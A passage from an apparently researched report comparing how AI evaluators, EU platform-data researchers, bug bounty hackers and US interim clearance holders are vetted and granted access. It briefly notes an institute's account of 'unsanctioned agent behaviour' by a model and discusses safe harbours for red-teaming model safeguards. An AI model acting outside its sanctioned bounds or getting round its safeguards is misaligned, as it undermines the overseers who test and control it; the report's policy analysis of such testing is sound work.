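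Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation as "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

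In October the administration reportedly dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, says American developers can again share models with AISI before release without coming into conflict with the administration. Narayan said the institute would keep its early access, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). Nobody had publicly accused AISI of mishandling a model. Even a competent, trusted evaluator can lose access because of a dispute between governments.

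### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has tried to let regulators, rather than companies, decide which researchers get access. Under Article 40(4) of its Digital Services Act (DSA), researchers can apply for non-public data held by online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The data must be used to study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections. Researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator responsible for the Act. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established decides, and for most large platforms that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

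The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure:

1. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the deciding regulator or to the regulator in the country of their own institution. Each applicant proves affiliation to a research organisation, declares independence from relevant commercial interests and commits to publishing the results free of charge. The application discloses the project's funding, explains why the data are necessary and describes how the team will protect them.
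2. The deciding regulator has 80 working days, about four months, to approve the application or explain why it can't. It can take longer in justified cases if it gives reasons and a new date.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that states what data to provide, how, from what date and until when. It also publishes a summary.
4. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if handing them over would create significant security or confidentiality problems. Commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal, but they may justify stricter conditions.
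5. If the regulator rejects those changes, the platform has five working days to propose mediation, which it must pay for. Setting up the mediation can take 20 working days and the mediation itself 40. The regulator can decline to take part, and if the talks fail its decision stands.

In Irish law, the *Broadcasting Act 2009*, as published by Ireland's Law Reform Commission, states that a platform "shall provide access" once the regulator has issued a reasoned request. Platforms can still appeal to a court. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson, warns that they may need to do so once the request is issued, within tight time limits, if they think the researcher is not entitled to any access.

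The conditions are demanding. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how two computer scientists and a legal scholar requested TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator told them that they had failed on five of seven points.

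Some of the reasons concerned substance, such as too little justification for the data and time periods they wanted. Others were more mundane, such as failing to prove that they were researchers. They worked full time at two universities, but their documents weren't in an official language of the deciding authority. They had also applied before much of the official guidance came out. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an application needs support from a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They accept strict safeguards and say that, as citizens, they would be disappointed if such sensitive data came without them.

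The regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September they had still not approved any, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. The standard 80 working days had by then passed, or almost passed, for all 49, so recent submission alone doesn't explain the lack of approvals. Regulators were asking applicants several rounds of questions before considering approval. This caution may prevent a leak that would discredit the whole scheme, but with no approvals there is no evidence yet about how well the data safeguards work.

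The DSA doesn't give researchers access to non-public data while they wait. They can use public data under a separate provision, Article 40(12), and Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells them to check first whether that would be enough. They apply to the platform itself for public data, and the results depend heavily on the platform. In March 2026 Bruns reported from another conference that X was rejecting about three quarters of applications, while TikTok was approving about three quarters. The two platforms may get different applicants, but probably not different enough to explain the gap.

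The European Commission has fined X, in part over researchers' access to data. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* explains that, under the Commission's decision, a platform can't use access costs to keep researchers from public data or reject them solely because they have no institutional affiliation. Researchers can also go to court. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, free access to public data until the end of June for research on the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, 2026).

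On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Researchers may then be able to request internal records about ChatGPT through a regulator. The delegated act's examples of such data include tests of new features and records of content moderation, but not model weights. Article 40 also doesn't give anyone permission to provoke a model into breaking its rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many open questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

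### Bringing the researcher to the data

A regulator that trusts a researcher's intentions may still doubt that a university laptop is safe for millions of private records. It can require the researcher to work in a secure processing environment, a locked-down computer system that holds the data. National statistics offices have long used similar arrangements for tax and health records.

Under the delegated act, the platform or a third party can run the environment. Each researcher logs in under a unique identity and sees only the data in the approved request. Researchers write and run their analysis inside the environment, without downloading the records. The operator keeps logs that an auditor could use to reconstruct what happened, and must provide enough computing power for the project.

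In a typical statistics office, the researcher then asks to take out a result, such as a table or chart, and a member of staff checks it before it is released. If a table shows the average income of the only doctor in a village, anyone who knows the village can work out whose income it is, so the checker would ask the researcher to merge that row with others. The delegated act doesn't spell out such a check, but it requires the operator to minimise the risk of anyone removing data without permission. The definition it borrows from the Data Governance Act, another EU law, lets the operator supervise downloads and exports.

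This lowers the maximum loss much more than a promise of confidentiality would. A dishonest researcher can memorise a few records or photograph the screen, but can't easily leave with the whole dataset. The drawback is that someone else sees the results before publication. If the platform runs the environment, it could cite privacy to delay an embarrassing chart, so a critic is safer with an independent operator. The delegated act does bar platforms from restricting researchers' analytical tools unless the regulator's request includes the restriction.

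AI companies could use the same approach to let outsiders study a model's weights without giving them a copy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls for shared rules on secure access to guard against theft and manipulation of models. Checking researchers' results before release would be harder than in a statistics office, though. A checker can make a table of incomes safe by merging rows, but can't do the same for a description of how to defeat a model's safeguards, because the finding itself is dangerous. It makes more sense to delay publishing such findings until the company has had time to fix the problem.

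### A safe harbour for testers

Most people who test AI models use ordinary accounts with no special access. If their testing breaks a company's terms, the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest that follows established practice for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close researchers' accounts for such research.

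Longpre and a larger group of co-authors extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for standard reports of AI flaws, rules of engagement for testers, and disclosure programmes that offer legal protection and cover more than conventional security bugs. They also wanted a way to send each report to every company the flaw affects, since a trick that works on one model often works on others.

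By 2024, Meta and Anthropic offered researchers some legal protection, but each company kept the right to decide at its "sole discretion" whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this discretion the most important thing to change, because researchers can't rely on a promise that the company can interpret after reading their results. OpenAI's researcher programme still falls short of a technical safe harbour, because suspended researchers have to appeal to OpenAI itself.

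Malicious users can claim the protection too, for example by saying that they are testing the safeguards when they are trying to extract instructions for a weapon. This isn't much of a problem for the legal safe harbour, because the promise covers only people acting in good faith, which a court can assess afterwards from their notes and reports. The threat of a lawsuit over terms of service also does little to deter criminals, and a company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors.

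The objection is much stronger against the technical safe harbour. A company stops an attack in progress by closing the attacker's account, and if it had to prove bad faith first, the attacker could keep using the system in the meantime. The company could reduce the problem by asking researchers to register before they start, with a university or another outside body vouching for them, and to test on separate accounts that it monitors closely. It could also suspend an account at once but let an independent reviewer decide quickly whether to restore it. Either change makes the safe harbour more like a vetted access programme and less useful to an unaffiliated person who stumbles on a flaw.

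### Who decides, and who can cut off a critic?

| | Who chooses the researchers | Reasons for a refusal | Who can end access early |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's researcher credits | OpenAI | Not promised | OpenAI, with an appeal to OpenAI |
| Early access for AISI and CAISI | The developer, by voluntary agreement | Not required in the UK; Anthropic gave IT Pro none over Mythos 5.1 | The developer, sometimes at a government's request |
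| Non-public data under the DSA | The regulator | Required | The regulator |
| Safe harbour, as proposed | Nobody, if the researcher acts in good faith | Not applicable | The company, but not at its sole discretion |

A company rarely has to revoke access to cut off a critic, because it can let the access expire or withhold its next model. OpenAI's credits run out after a year, and researchers must apply again for more. AISI published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5 shortly before IT Pro reported that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, and the White House's later request suggests that US policy may have been the reason. But Anthropic didn't explain its decision, so outsiders couldn't rule out retaliation.

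The DSA gives a critic more protection. A platform can report a researcher to the regulator, but the regulator must investigate and hear the researcher's side before ending access for failure to meet the conditions. The platform can also ask for changes, propose mediation or appeal. Any of these can delay the research by months, and a long enough delay harms an election study as much as a refusal would.

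The British arrangement has the weakest guarantees but has so far produced the most research. AISI published its findings on Mythos within a week of the announcement, while the regulators went more than ten months without approving any request for non-public data. A law that required developers to give AISI early access, with written reasons for any exception, might combine the speed of the British arrangement with some of the protection in the European one. It would work only for a few institutes that a government already trusts, and it couldn't by itself stop another government from forbidding its companies to comply.

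## How do bug bounty programmes decide which hackers to trust?

AISI can't test an unreleased model until the developer hands it over. Bug bounty hunters rarely have that problem, because most of their targets are websites, apps and phones that anyone can use. A criminal can probe the same login page without joining a programme. A bounty programme mostly gives a hacker permission to look for flaws and the attention of someone who can fix them, plus money if the flaws are real.

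Without permission, looking for bugs can break a contract or the law. Apple's bounty *Terms and Conditions* exempt good-faith research from the licence clauses that forbid taking its software apart. The exemption doesn't cover Apple Pay, internal systems or phishing, and participants may not damage other people's data without their consent.

Some programmes also give hackers access or information that an outsider couldn't get. HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations, lets its customers give hackers login details for private areas of a system. A private programme may also tell hackers about systems they would not otherwise have found. This is much closer to the restricted access that AI companies grant, and fewer hackers get it.

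### From invitation to payment

In principle, anyone can report to a public programme, while a private one requires an invitation. The hacker reads the scope, which lists the systems and kinds of attack the programme allows, then looks for flaws and files a confidential report. In a step called triage, a reviewer checks that the flaw is real and new. The company fixes the flaw and pays the hacker according to its severity.

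Apple rewards only the first complete report of a flaw. It wants a working exploit or a reliable demonstration, with numbered steps for reproducing the flaw. It normally decides on the reward after fixing the flaw, but pays sooner for reports that use Target Flags, markers in its software that a researcher captures to prove that an attack succeeded. The top reward is $2 million, and bonuses can take it above $5 million, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026).

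### How HackerOne scores a hacker

Every HackerOne profile starts with 100 reputation points. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, the score then depends on what programmes make of the hacker's reports:

| What the programme does with a report | Reputation | Counts towards signal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it as valid | +7 | Yes |
| Closes it as a duplicate of a resolved report that wasn't yet public | +2 | No |
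| Closes it as informative, meaning useful but not something to fix | 0 | No |
| Closes it as not applicable | −5 | Yes |
| Marks it as spam | −10 | Yes |

A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with what the programme usually pays.

Because reputation is a running total, a hacker can build it up with many mediocre reports. HackerOne therefore also calculates signal, the average number of points per report, which excludes points for bounties and ranges from −10 to 7. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* describes two hackers who each have 141 reputation points. One has a signal of 4.6 and the other 2.09, so the first has the better record of sending valid reports. A third score, impact, is the average number of points per bounty and shows how serious a hacker's findings tend to be.

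Programmes can limit how many reports a hacker may submit if the hacker's signal over the past 365 days is too low. They can set the threshold anywhere from −1.0 to 7.0, or have none, according to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*. Most use the default of 0.0. HackerOne suggests 1.0 for new programmes and warns that only a minority of active researchers get above 3.0.

These numbers are easier to judge as success rates. Suppose a share *v* of a hacker's counted reports are valid and the programmes close the rest as not applicable. The hacker's signal is then 7*v* − 5(1 − *v*), or 12*v* − 5. A signal of 0.0 requires about 42 percent of the reports to be valid, 1.0 requires half and 3.0 requires two thirds. Bugcrowd, a rival platform, states its standard for private programmes as a success rate of at least 50 percent valid submissions in the last 90 days.

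### Trial reports

A hacker below a programme's threshold can still send it trial reports. HackerOne allows each hacker three, shared across all the programmes the hacker doesn't qualify for, and a programme can limit each hacker to one or two open trial reports. If a programme accepts any of the hacker's reports as valid, the allowance goes back to three. If a report duplicates a valid one that wasn't yet public, the hacker gets one trial report back. A hacker who uses all three without success has to wait 90 days before sending more.

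This probation is fairly forgiving, because one good report in three is enough to keep going. But HackerOne calculates signal only after a hacker has more than three closed reports, so even a newcomer whose first three are excellent has to keep using trial reports for a while.

Duplicates are a bigger problem for newcomers. If a hacker finds a real flaw a day after someone else, they get a couple of reputation points and perhaps a trial report back, but the finding doesn't improve their signal. AI tools lead many people to the same flaws, so a beginner can now find real flaws repeatedly without making much progress.

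Some programmes are stricter than the platform. The maintainers of Node.js, software that runs JavaScript on servers, require a signal of 1.0. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, since 19 February 2026 researchers with no signal can't submit through HackerOne and have to contact the project's security team on Slack. Newcomers can still report vulnerabilities this way, but they have to know about it and get someone's attention.

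### Private programmes

To join a private programme on HackerOne, a hacker needs an established reputation, a signal of at least zero and no violations of the code of conduct. HackerOne's *Invitations* describes an algorithm that picks from hackers with at least one valid report or more than 25 points from capture-the-flag exercises (practice hacking puzzles). Each programme can also require identity verification or a background check, set a minimum reputation or exclude certain countries.

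Good scores don't guarantee an invitation, because HackerOne sends invitations when a programme is getting fewer valid reports than it wants. It recommends that programmes start with a target of five valid reports every 30 days, and it pauses invitations once the target is reached. A hacker's chance of being invited therefore depends partly on how many valid reports other hackers submit. HackerOne also forbids hackers from asking a private programme for an invitation or discussing the private programmes they have joined.

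GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, has a more predictable route. As GitHub (2026) announced in July, researchers qualify for its invitation-only VIP programme with one critical finding, two high-severity findings, four medium or seven low. The difference in pay is large:

| Severity | Public programme | VIP programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
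| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

VIP researchers also get faster replies and work more closely with GitHub's engineers. Someone who qualifies by reporting seven low-severity flaws earns only $1,750 for them, so the main reward is VIP status and its benefits.

### Platforms that vet first

Synack, a company that sells security testing by freelance hackers, vets them before they can access a client's systems. Applicants to its Red Team go through a résumé review, a waiting list, a hacking test, an interview, and a background and identity check, followed by training. Synack's *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers* puts the historical acceptance rate at under 10 percent.

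Synack lets applicants with certain professional certificates skip the early steps. Holders of the OSEP, a penetration testing certificate from the training company OffSec, skip the résumé review, the waiting list and the hacking test. None of the certificates Synack lists replaces the interview or the background check. This is sensible, since an exam is good evidence of skill but poor evidence of character.

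Nationality and residence matter too. In one job advert, Synack excludes people who live in countries under US sanctions or trade restrictions, and gives China and Russia as examples. For work on public sector systems, Synack has asked for citizens of the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia or New Zealand. These rules may reduce the risk of admitting a foreign agent, but they also exclude many skilled people for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

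Synack monitors its members after admitting them. All testing traffic goes through Synack's own network connection, which records everything and lets the company pause or stop a test at the push of a button. Synack also rotates targets among members. It runs no public programmes that pay bounties, because it thinks they could encourage unethical hacking or provide cover for it. For example, someone caught breaking into a company with a public bounty can claim they were about to report the flaw.

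The US Department of Defense has combined open entry with background checks. Its first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016 and covered several public websites but no critical systems. SecurityWeek reported that participants had to be "US persons", a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents, and could not be on a Treasury sanctions list. The department then ran a basic criminal check on anyone who submitted a qualifying report, although Fortune (2016) reported that participants could opt out.

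The criminal check therefore came after the hacking, so it could affect who the department paid but couldn't protect the websites. That was a reasonable choice for sites that anyone in the world could already attack. According to SecurityWeek, a draft plan for a later round, Hack the Pentagon 3.0, called instead for "a private community of skilled and trusted researchers", possibly limited to US persons.

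### How AI strained the ladders in 2026

All these systems depend on people reading reports. An AI model can write a convincing report in minutes, but checking whether the flaw it describes exists can take an engineer hours.

The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, started a bug bounty with HackerOne in April 2019 and ended it on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, called the decision an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project moved its reports to GitHub, found the tools there inadequate and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, but no longer paid for reports. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the flood of reports had largely stopped, but he wasn't sure whether this was because of the missing reward or the change of platform.

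The lull was short, and by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all showed signs of AI use, but most were now good. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that 15 to 16 percent were real vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. Better AI models are a more likely main cause of the improvement than the end of bounty payments, because maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend. Ending the payments may still have driven away people who sent in junk.

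Better reports didn't make the work easier for curl's seven maintainers. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg said that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The team then announced that it would take no reports from 1 July to 3 August, according to Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026). A signal threshold does little to reduce this workload because it is designed to filter out bad reports, and the maintainers had too many good ones.

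Apple instead capped how many new reports a researcher can have open at once and added a 30-day cool-off period in June, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. The limits became public in August because of Bynario, a seven-person start-up that had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks. Bynario had sent Apple eight reports in 2025 and five in 2026 when it hit the restriction. At that point it had an exploit that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, and it couldn't report it.

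Apple says researchers can easily ask for a higher limit, and it contacted Bynario after the Financial Times took up the story. The cap protects reviewers' time and probably doesn't harm a beginner with a single bug. It is hardest on small teams that are new to Apple but have many bugs to report, because they lack a long record and usually have no press coverage to draw Apple's attention.

Apple also penalises bad reports. It may stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly submit ineligible ones, such as unvalidated AI findings, and it may permanently remove anyone who has more than two such pauses. Even during a pause, it will process a report that includes a captured Target Flag or a complete virtual copy of the system that demonstrates the problem. This exception is the best idea in any of the 2026 rules because it lets Apple consider a report from a researcher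 with no record. Programmes use reputation to guess whether a report is worth reading, and a captured flag makes most of that guessing unnecessary. The rule is limited, however, because Apple offers flags for only some kinds of flaw.

On 1 October, Google stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for the open-source software it releases, such as the programming language Go. It said the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The company promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and pointed researchers to its other programmes. The pause saves time for Google's engineers and for open-source maintainers, but it applies equally to spammers and to researchers with ten years of valid reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for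 flaws in widely used open-source software, also stopped taking new reports for a time in 2026, according to SecurityWeek.

In July, GitHub responded more mildly to the same pressure. It added a signal requirement to its public programme and moved the best pay to the VIP tier. It said newcomers would get up to four trial reports, though HackerOne's current limit is three.

Bug bounties as a whole are not shrinking. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says payments to researchers rose 26 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. But she also expects routine bugs to become harder to earn money from, because automated tools find them so easily. Most beginners presumably used to earn their first points from those bugs. If so, beginners are losing their usual way to get started,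 even in programmes that haven't changed their rules.

### Skill, accuracy and intent

A high signal is good evidence that a hacker can find flaws and describe them accurately, but very weak evidence of what they do with the flaws they don't report. Someone could send GitHub seven minor bugs, qualify for the VIP programme, sell a critical bug elsewhere and still have the same scores as an honest researcher. Criminals have said they collected bounties from their own victims.

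Conduct rules help only when someone notices a violation. A background check adds evidence from outside the platform, but a capable criminal who has never been caught would also have a clean record. Synack's recordings reveal more about how a person behaves because they capture what a tester does on a client's network. However, they miss anything the tester does over another connection, which is a serious gap when the target is on the public internet.

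A hacker's honesty matters less in a public programme, because the company can fix a reported flaw whether or not the hacker is honest, and a dishonest hacker gains little access by taking part. The risk is greater when hackers move up to private programmes, which may give them working accounts or details of unannounced systems. Unless a private programme uses the optional identity and background checks, it gives hackers this access largely because their bug reports have been accurate.

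Other organisations that grant access can have the same problem if they rely on the same record. For example, Anthropic accepts CVE credit from testing firms, but the credit doesn't show whether the firm used the flaw before reporting it.

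## How do interim security clearances work?

An interim security clearance lets a new employee see some government secrets while the government is still investigating the employee's background. The investigation takes months and covers matters such as debts, arrests, drug use and relatives abroad, whereas a bug bounty judges hackers mainly by the flaws they report. The United States is the easiest country to study because it publishes its rules, especially those for the employees of defence contractors.

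### The ordinary clearance

Nobody can apply for an American clearance on their own. Under the contractor security rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, an employer has to sponsor the applicant, and can do so only after deciding that work on a classified contract requires access. The employer can sponsor its own staff and consultants, or someone who has accepted a written job offer. It may not build up a reserve of cleared people for contracts it might win later. The AI companies ask applicants to their cyber programmes what they plan to do, but don't require them to have a customer for the work.

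The applicant fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire about their past. The employer's security officer may use the answers only to check that the form is complete. Investigators then check records and, where necessary, interview people, with a deeper investigation for Top Secret access than for Secret. Intelligence agencies may add a polygraph test and a psychological examination. The whole procedure takes nine to 12 months on average, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

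An official called an adjudicator makes the decision under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets clearance policy across the government, published the directive as *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers.

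The adjudicator weighs the good and the bad in an applicant's history together, which SEAD 4 calls the whole-person concept. An old offence counts for less than a recent one. The adjudicator also considers how serious the offence was, whether the applicant has changed and whether someone could use the offence to put pressure on them. One problem can still be enough for a refusal. Lying on the form is a serious concern in itself, because the process depends on applicants describing their own past.

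SEAD 4 requires adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so they should prefer refusing a good applicant to admitting a bad one, but they refuse few people. In March, the director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears contractors' cases, told the government's advisory committee on contractor security that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably (minutes, NISPPAC 2026). Some people with bad records presumably drop out or never apply.

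The approval rate is also high because adjudicators look for reasons to distrust an applicant and grant the clearance if they don't find enough. On allegiance, SEAD 4 concludes that "there is no positive test", only negative indicators. Adjudicators can also put a doubtful applicant on something close to probation, by approving the clearance with a warning that the applicant may lose it after further incidents.

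A clearance only makes someone eligible to see classified information. To see a particular document, they must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their work requires the information. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines has no right to read reports about satellites.

### What an interim clearance allows

An interim clearance is now officially called temporary eligibility. ODNI's *Temporary Eligibility* (2020) sets the policy for the whole executive branch, and also covers one-time access to classified information and temporary access at a higher level. Each agency makes its own decisions. Older Navy rules, *Temporary Access (Interim Clearance)*, let commanding officers grant interim clearances.

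For contractors, the decision belongs to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also runs most background investigations. DCSA's *Interim Clearances* explains that the agency routinely considers every contractor applicant for an interim clearance and decides as the investigation begins. An archived guide, *Processing an Applicant for an Industrial Personnel Security Clearance*, lists four requirements:

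- a favourable review of the SF-86
- a favourable fingerprint check
- proof of US citizenship
- a favourable review of local records, if there are any to review.

For an interim Top Secret clearance, officials also waited for the first results from the investigators.

The rules allow an interim clearance only if there is no evidence of adverse information, whereas an adjudicator deciding on a final clearance can weigh a bad debt against a good record. The interim standard is less strict than it sounds, because finding no evidence after four quick checks means much less than finding none after an investigation. Most of what officials know at this stage comes from the applicant. *Interim Clearances for Industrial Personnel Clearance Applicants*, older official guidance, acknowledges that the adjudicator ultimately "has to rely on the information provided".

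An interim Secret clearance generally gives its holder the level of access they applied for, whereas an applicant waiting for Anthropic's Red Team Access can use only a lower tier. The interim clearance does not cover Restricted Data (which concerns nuclear weapons), NATO information, or communications security material such as encryption keys, all of which require a final Secret clearance. An interim Top Secret clearance gives access to Top Secret information, but its holder can see those three categories only if they already have a final Secret clearance, and only up to the Secret level. The office that controls the information decides whether an interim clearance is enough for intelligence sources and methods and for the most tightly held military programmes.

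The exceptions keep people with interim clearances away from some of the most damaging secrets. How much else they can read depends on how carefully their employer applies the need-to-know rule.

An interim clearance normally lasts until the investigation is complete and an adjudicator makes a final decision. The rules cap it at one year unless DCSA approves an extension. If investigators find unfavourable information, DCSA can withdraw the clearance while the case continues.

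The holder of an interim clearance can't appeal its withdrawal, because the rules don't treat a withdrawal as a denial. A Department of Defense directive (1992) excludes withdrawn interim clearances from its hearing process. Officials don't have to give a reason for refusing or withdrawing an interim clearance, though the job site ClearanceJobs notes that the applicant can request the reason under the Privacy Act. The applicant still gets a final decision and can contest it.

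This arrangement makes some sense, since a hearing could easily outlast the interim period. But it harms people who did nothing wrong, because their employer may not be able to keep their job open. If the person is an executive whose clearance the company needs to hold its own, the company must also remove them from that position or lose its temporary clearance.

### How long the interim period lasts

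DCSA gave the advisory committee its latest waiting times for contractors in September 2026. ClearanceJobs reports these averages, in days:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

Earlier reported waits are shorter, partly because they exclude the slowest tenth of cases. Without those cases, contractors waited 156 days for a Secret clearance and 227 for Top Secret in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to ClearanceJobs.

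Adjudication now takes longer than the investigation. DCSA officials said in March that they had worked through a backlog of investigations, which sent a surge of finished cases to the adjudicators. About 12,000 cases had accumulated awaiting adjudication.

The risk from an interim clearance depends more on how long the investigation takes than on the total processing time, because DCSA can withdraw the clearance as soon as an investigator finds a hidden conviction, without waiting for the final decision. In an average Secret case, investigators finish about 80 days after the case starts. During much of the remaining wait, officials already have the person's record. However, difficult cases probably take longer than average, and they are the most likely to end badly. DCSA hopes to shorten the early stages further, and *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency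 says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how the agency is trying to have AI make very small decisions and pass the results to a human.

There is less information about interim decisions. *DCSA Processing Times*, an employer guide from the job site ClearedJobs.Net, notes that nobody publishes how many days a contractor waits for an interim clearance. There doesn't seem to be a current public figure for the share of applicants who get one either. ClearanceJobs (2018) reported that the Defense Department had issued 80,000 to contractors in a year, but didn't report how many it had refused. ClearanceJobs also called a total for the whole government nearly impossible to find because each agency issues its own.

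The government does publish figures for a related decision, the preliminary determination, which lets someone start a job while the investigation continues. In early 2026 this took 23 days for high-risk positions and eight for moderate-risk ones. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, another ClearedJobs.Net guide, thirteen agencies made more than 144,000 of these decisions in 2025, saving an estimated 132 days on each. But a preliminary determination doesn't give access to classified information. In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA still had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

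Even the published statistics may be unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 63 percent of ODNI's clearance statistics were inaccurate or incomplete, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Clearance Office's Numbers Are Mostly Wrong* (2026). One error in the waiting times lasted from 2020 to 2024.

### The people the first checks missed

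In September 2017 Daniel Payne, who then led DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, told an intelligence conference: "I've got murderers who have access to classified information". He also mentioned rapists and paedophiles. According to Government Executive's *Leadership Vacancies Have Slowed Security Clearance Reform, Officials Say* (2017), he was withdrawing interim clearances from such people every week. PBS quotes him as saying, "If we don't do interim clearances, nothing gets done." Payne said the Defense Department's workload made them necessary, although the CIA didn't allow them.

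The remark caused alarm, and Government Executive's *No, the Government Doesn't Have a Problem With Murderers Getting Security Clearances* (2017) called it misleading. House Oversight Democrats (2017) announced that Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, had written to Payne and other officials for an explanation. The Defense Security Service replied with figures that are more useful than the remark.

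The figures cover 486 contractor employees who received a final denial in 2017, after interim decisions made from 2014 to 2016. The agency had refused 321 of them an interim clearance and granted one to the other 165. The quick checks had therefore stopped about two thirds of the people the full process later rejected.

Of the 165 who got through, 151 had undisclosed problems that the first checks missed. The agency withdrew 143 of the interim clearances because of what investigators learned. The other 22 people presumably kept theirs until the final denial. The system was weakest against the people it most needed to catch, because it gave interim clearances to some applicants who lied about bad records and mostly refused those who were honest about them.

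Payne's letter doesn't give a number for murderers or rapists. Money problems were a reason for most of the 486 denials (378). Criminal conduct was a reason for 63, but the letter doesn't separate the people who had held interim clearances from those who hadn't. It describes one man who got an interim Secret clearance in 2015 without disclosing that he had been charged with the felony rape of a child. Prosecutors had reduced the charge to a misdemeanour, and a court had found him guilty. The FBI checks missed the arrest, and investigators found it only when they asked local police.

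It is hard to say how common such failures were. The 165 cases amount to about one for every 500 of the 80,000 interim clearances that contractors received in a year. The true rate is probably higher, because the backlog stood at more than 700,000 cases and many bad ones had yet to reach a decision. ClearanceJobs compared the 165 cases with the 2.5 million investigations that the government ran that year, which makes the problem look tiny, but that total covers far more than contractors with interim clearances. The letter counts people the first checks were wrong about and doesn't report whether any of them leaked or misused a secret.

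The backlog made each mistake last longer. Payne testified that 58,000 contractor employees had held interim clearances for between six months and two years. Under Defense Department guidance at the time, these were supposed to expire after six months, but the department wasn't following it. The current one-year limit allows extensions, so it will hold only if investigations stay reasonably fast.

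In a September 2026 audit, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that dozens of immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns that officials already knew about (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). The department disputes this and says it is incorrect to suggest that the employees had held national security positions for years without proper vetting. If the inspector general is right, a faster investigation wouldn't have helped, because the failure came after someone had raised the concern.

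### When spies start spying

Background checks can find only what has already happened, and two of the most damaging American spies began spying years after they were hired. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and began spying in 1979.

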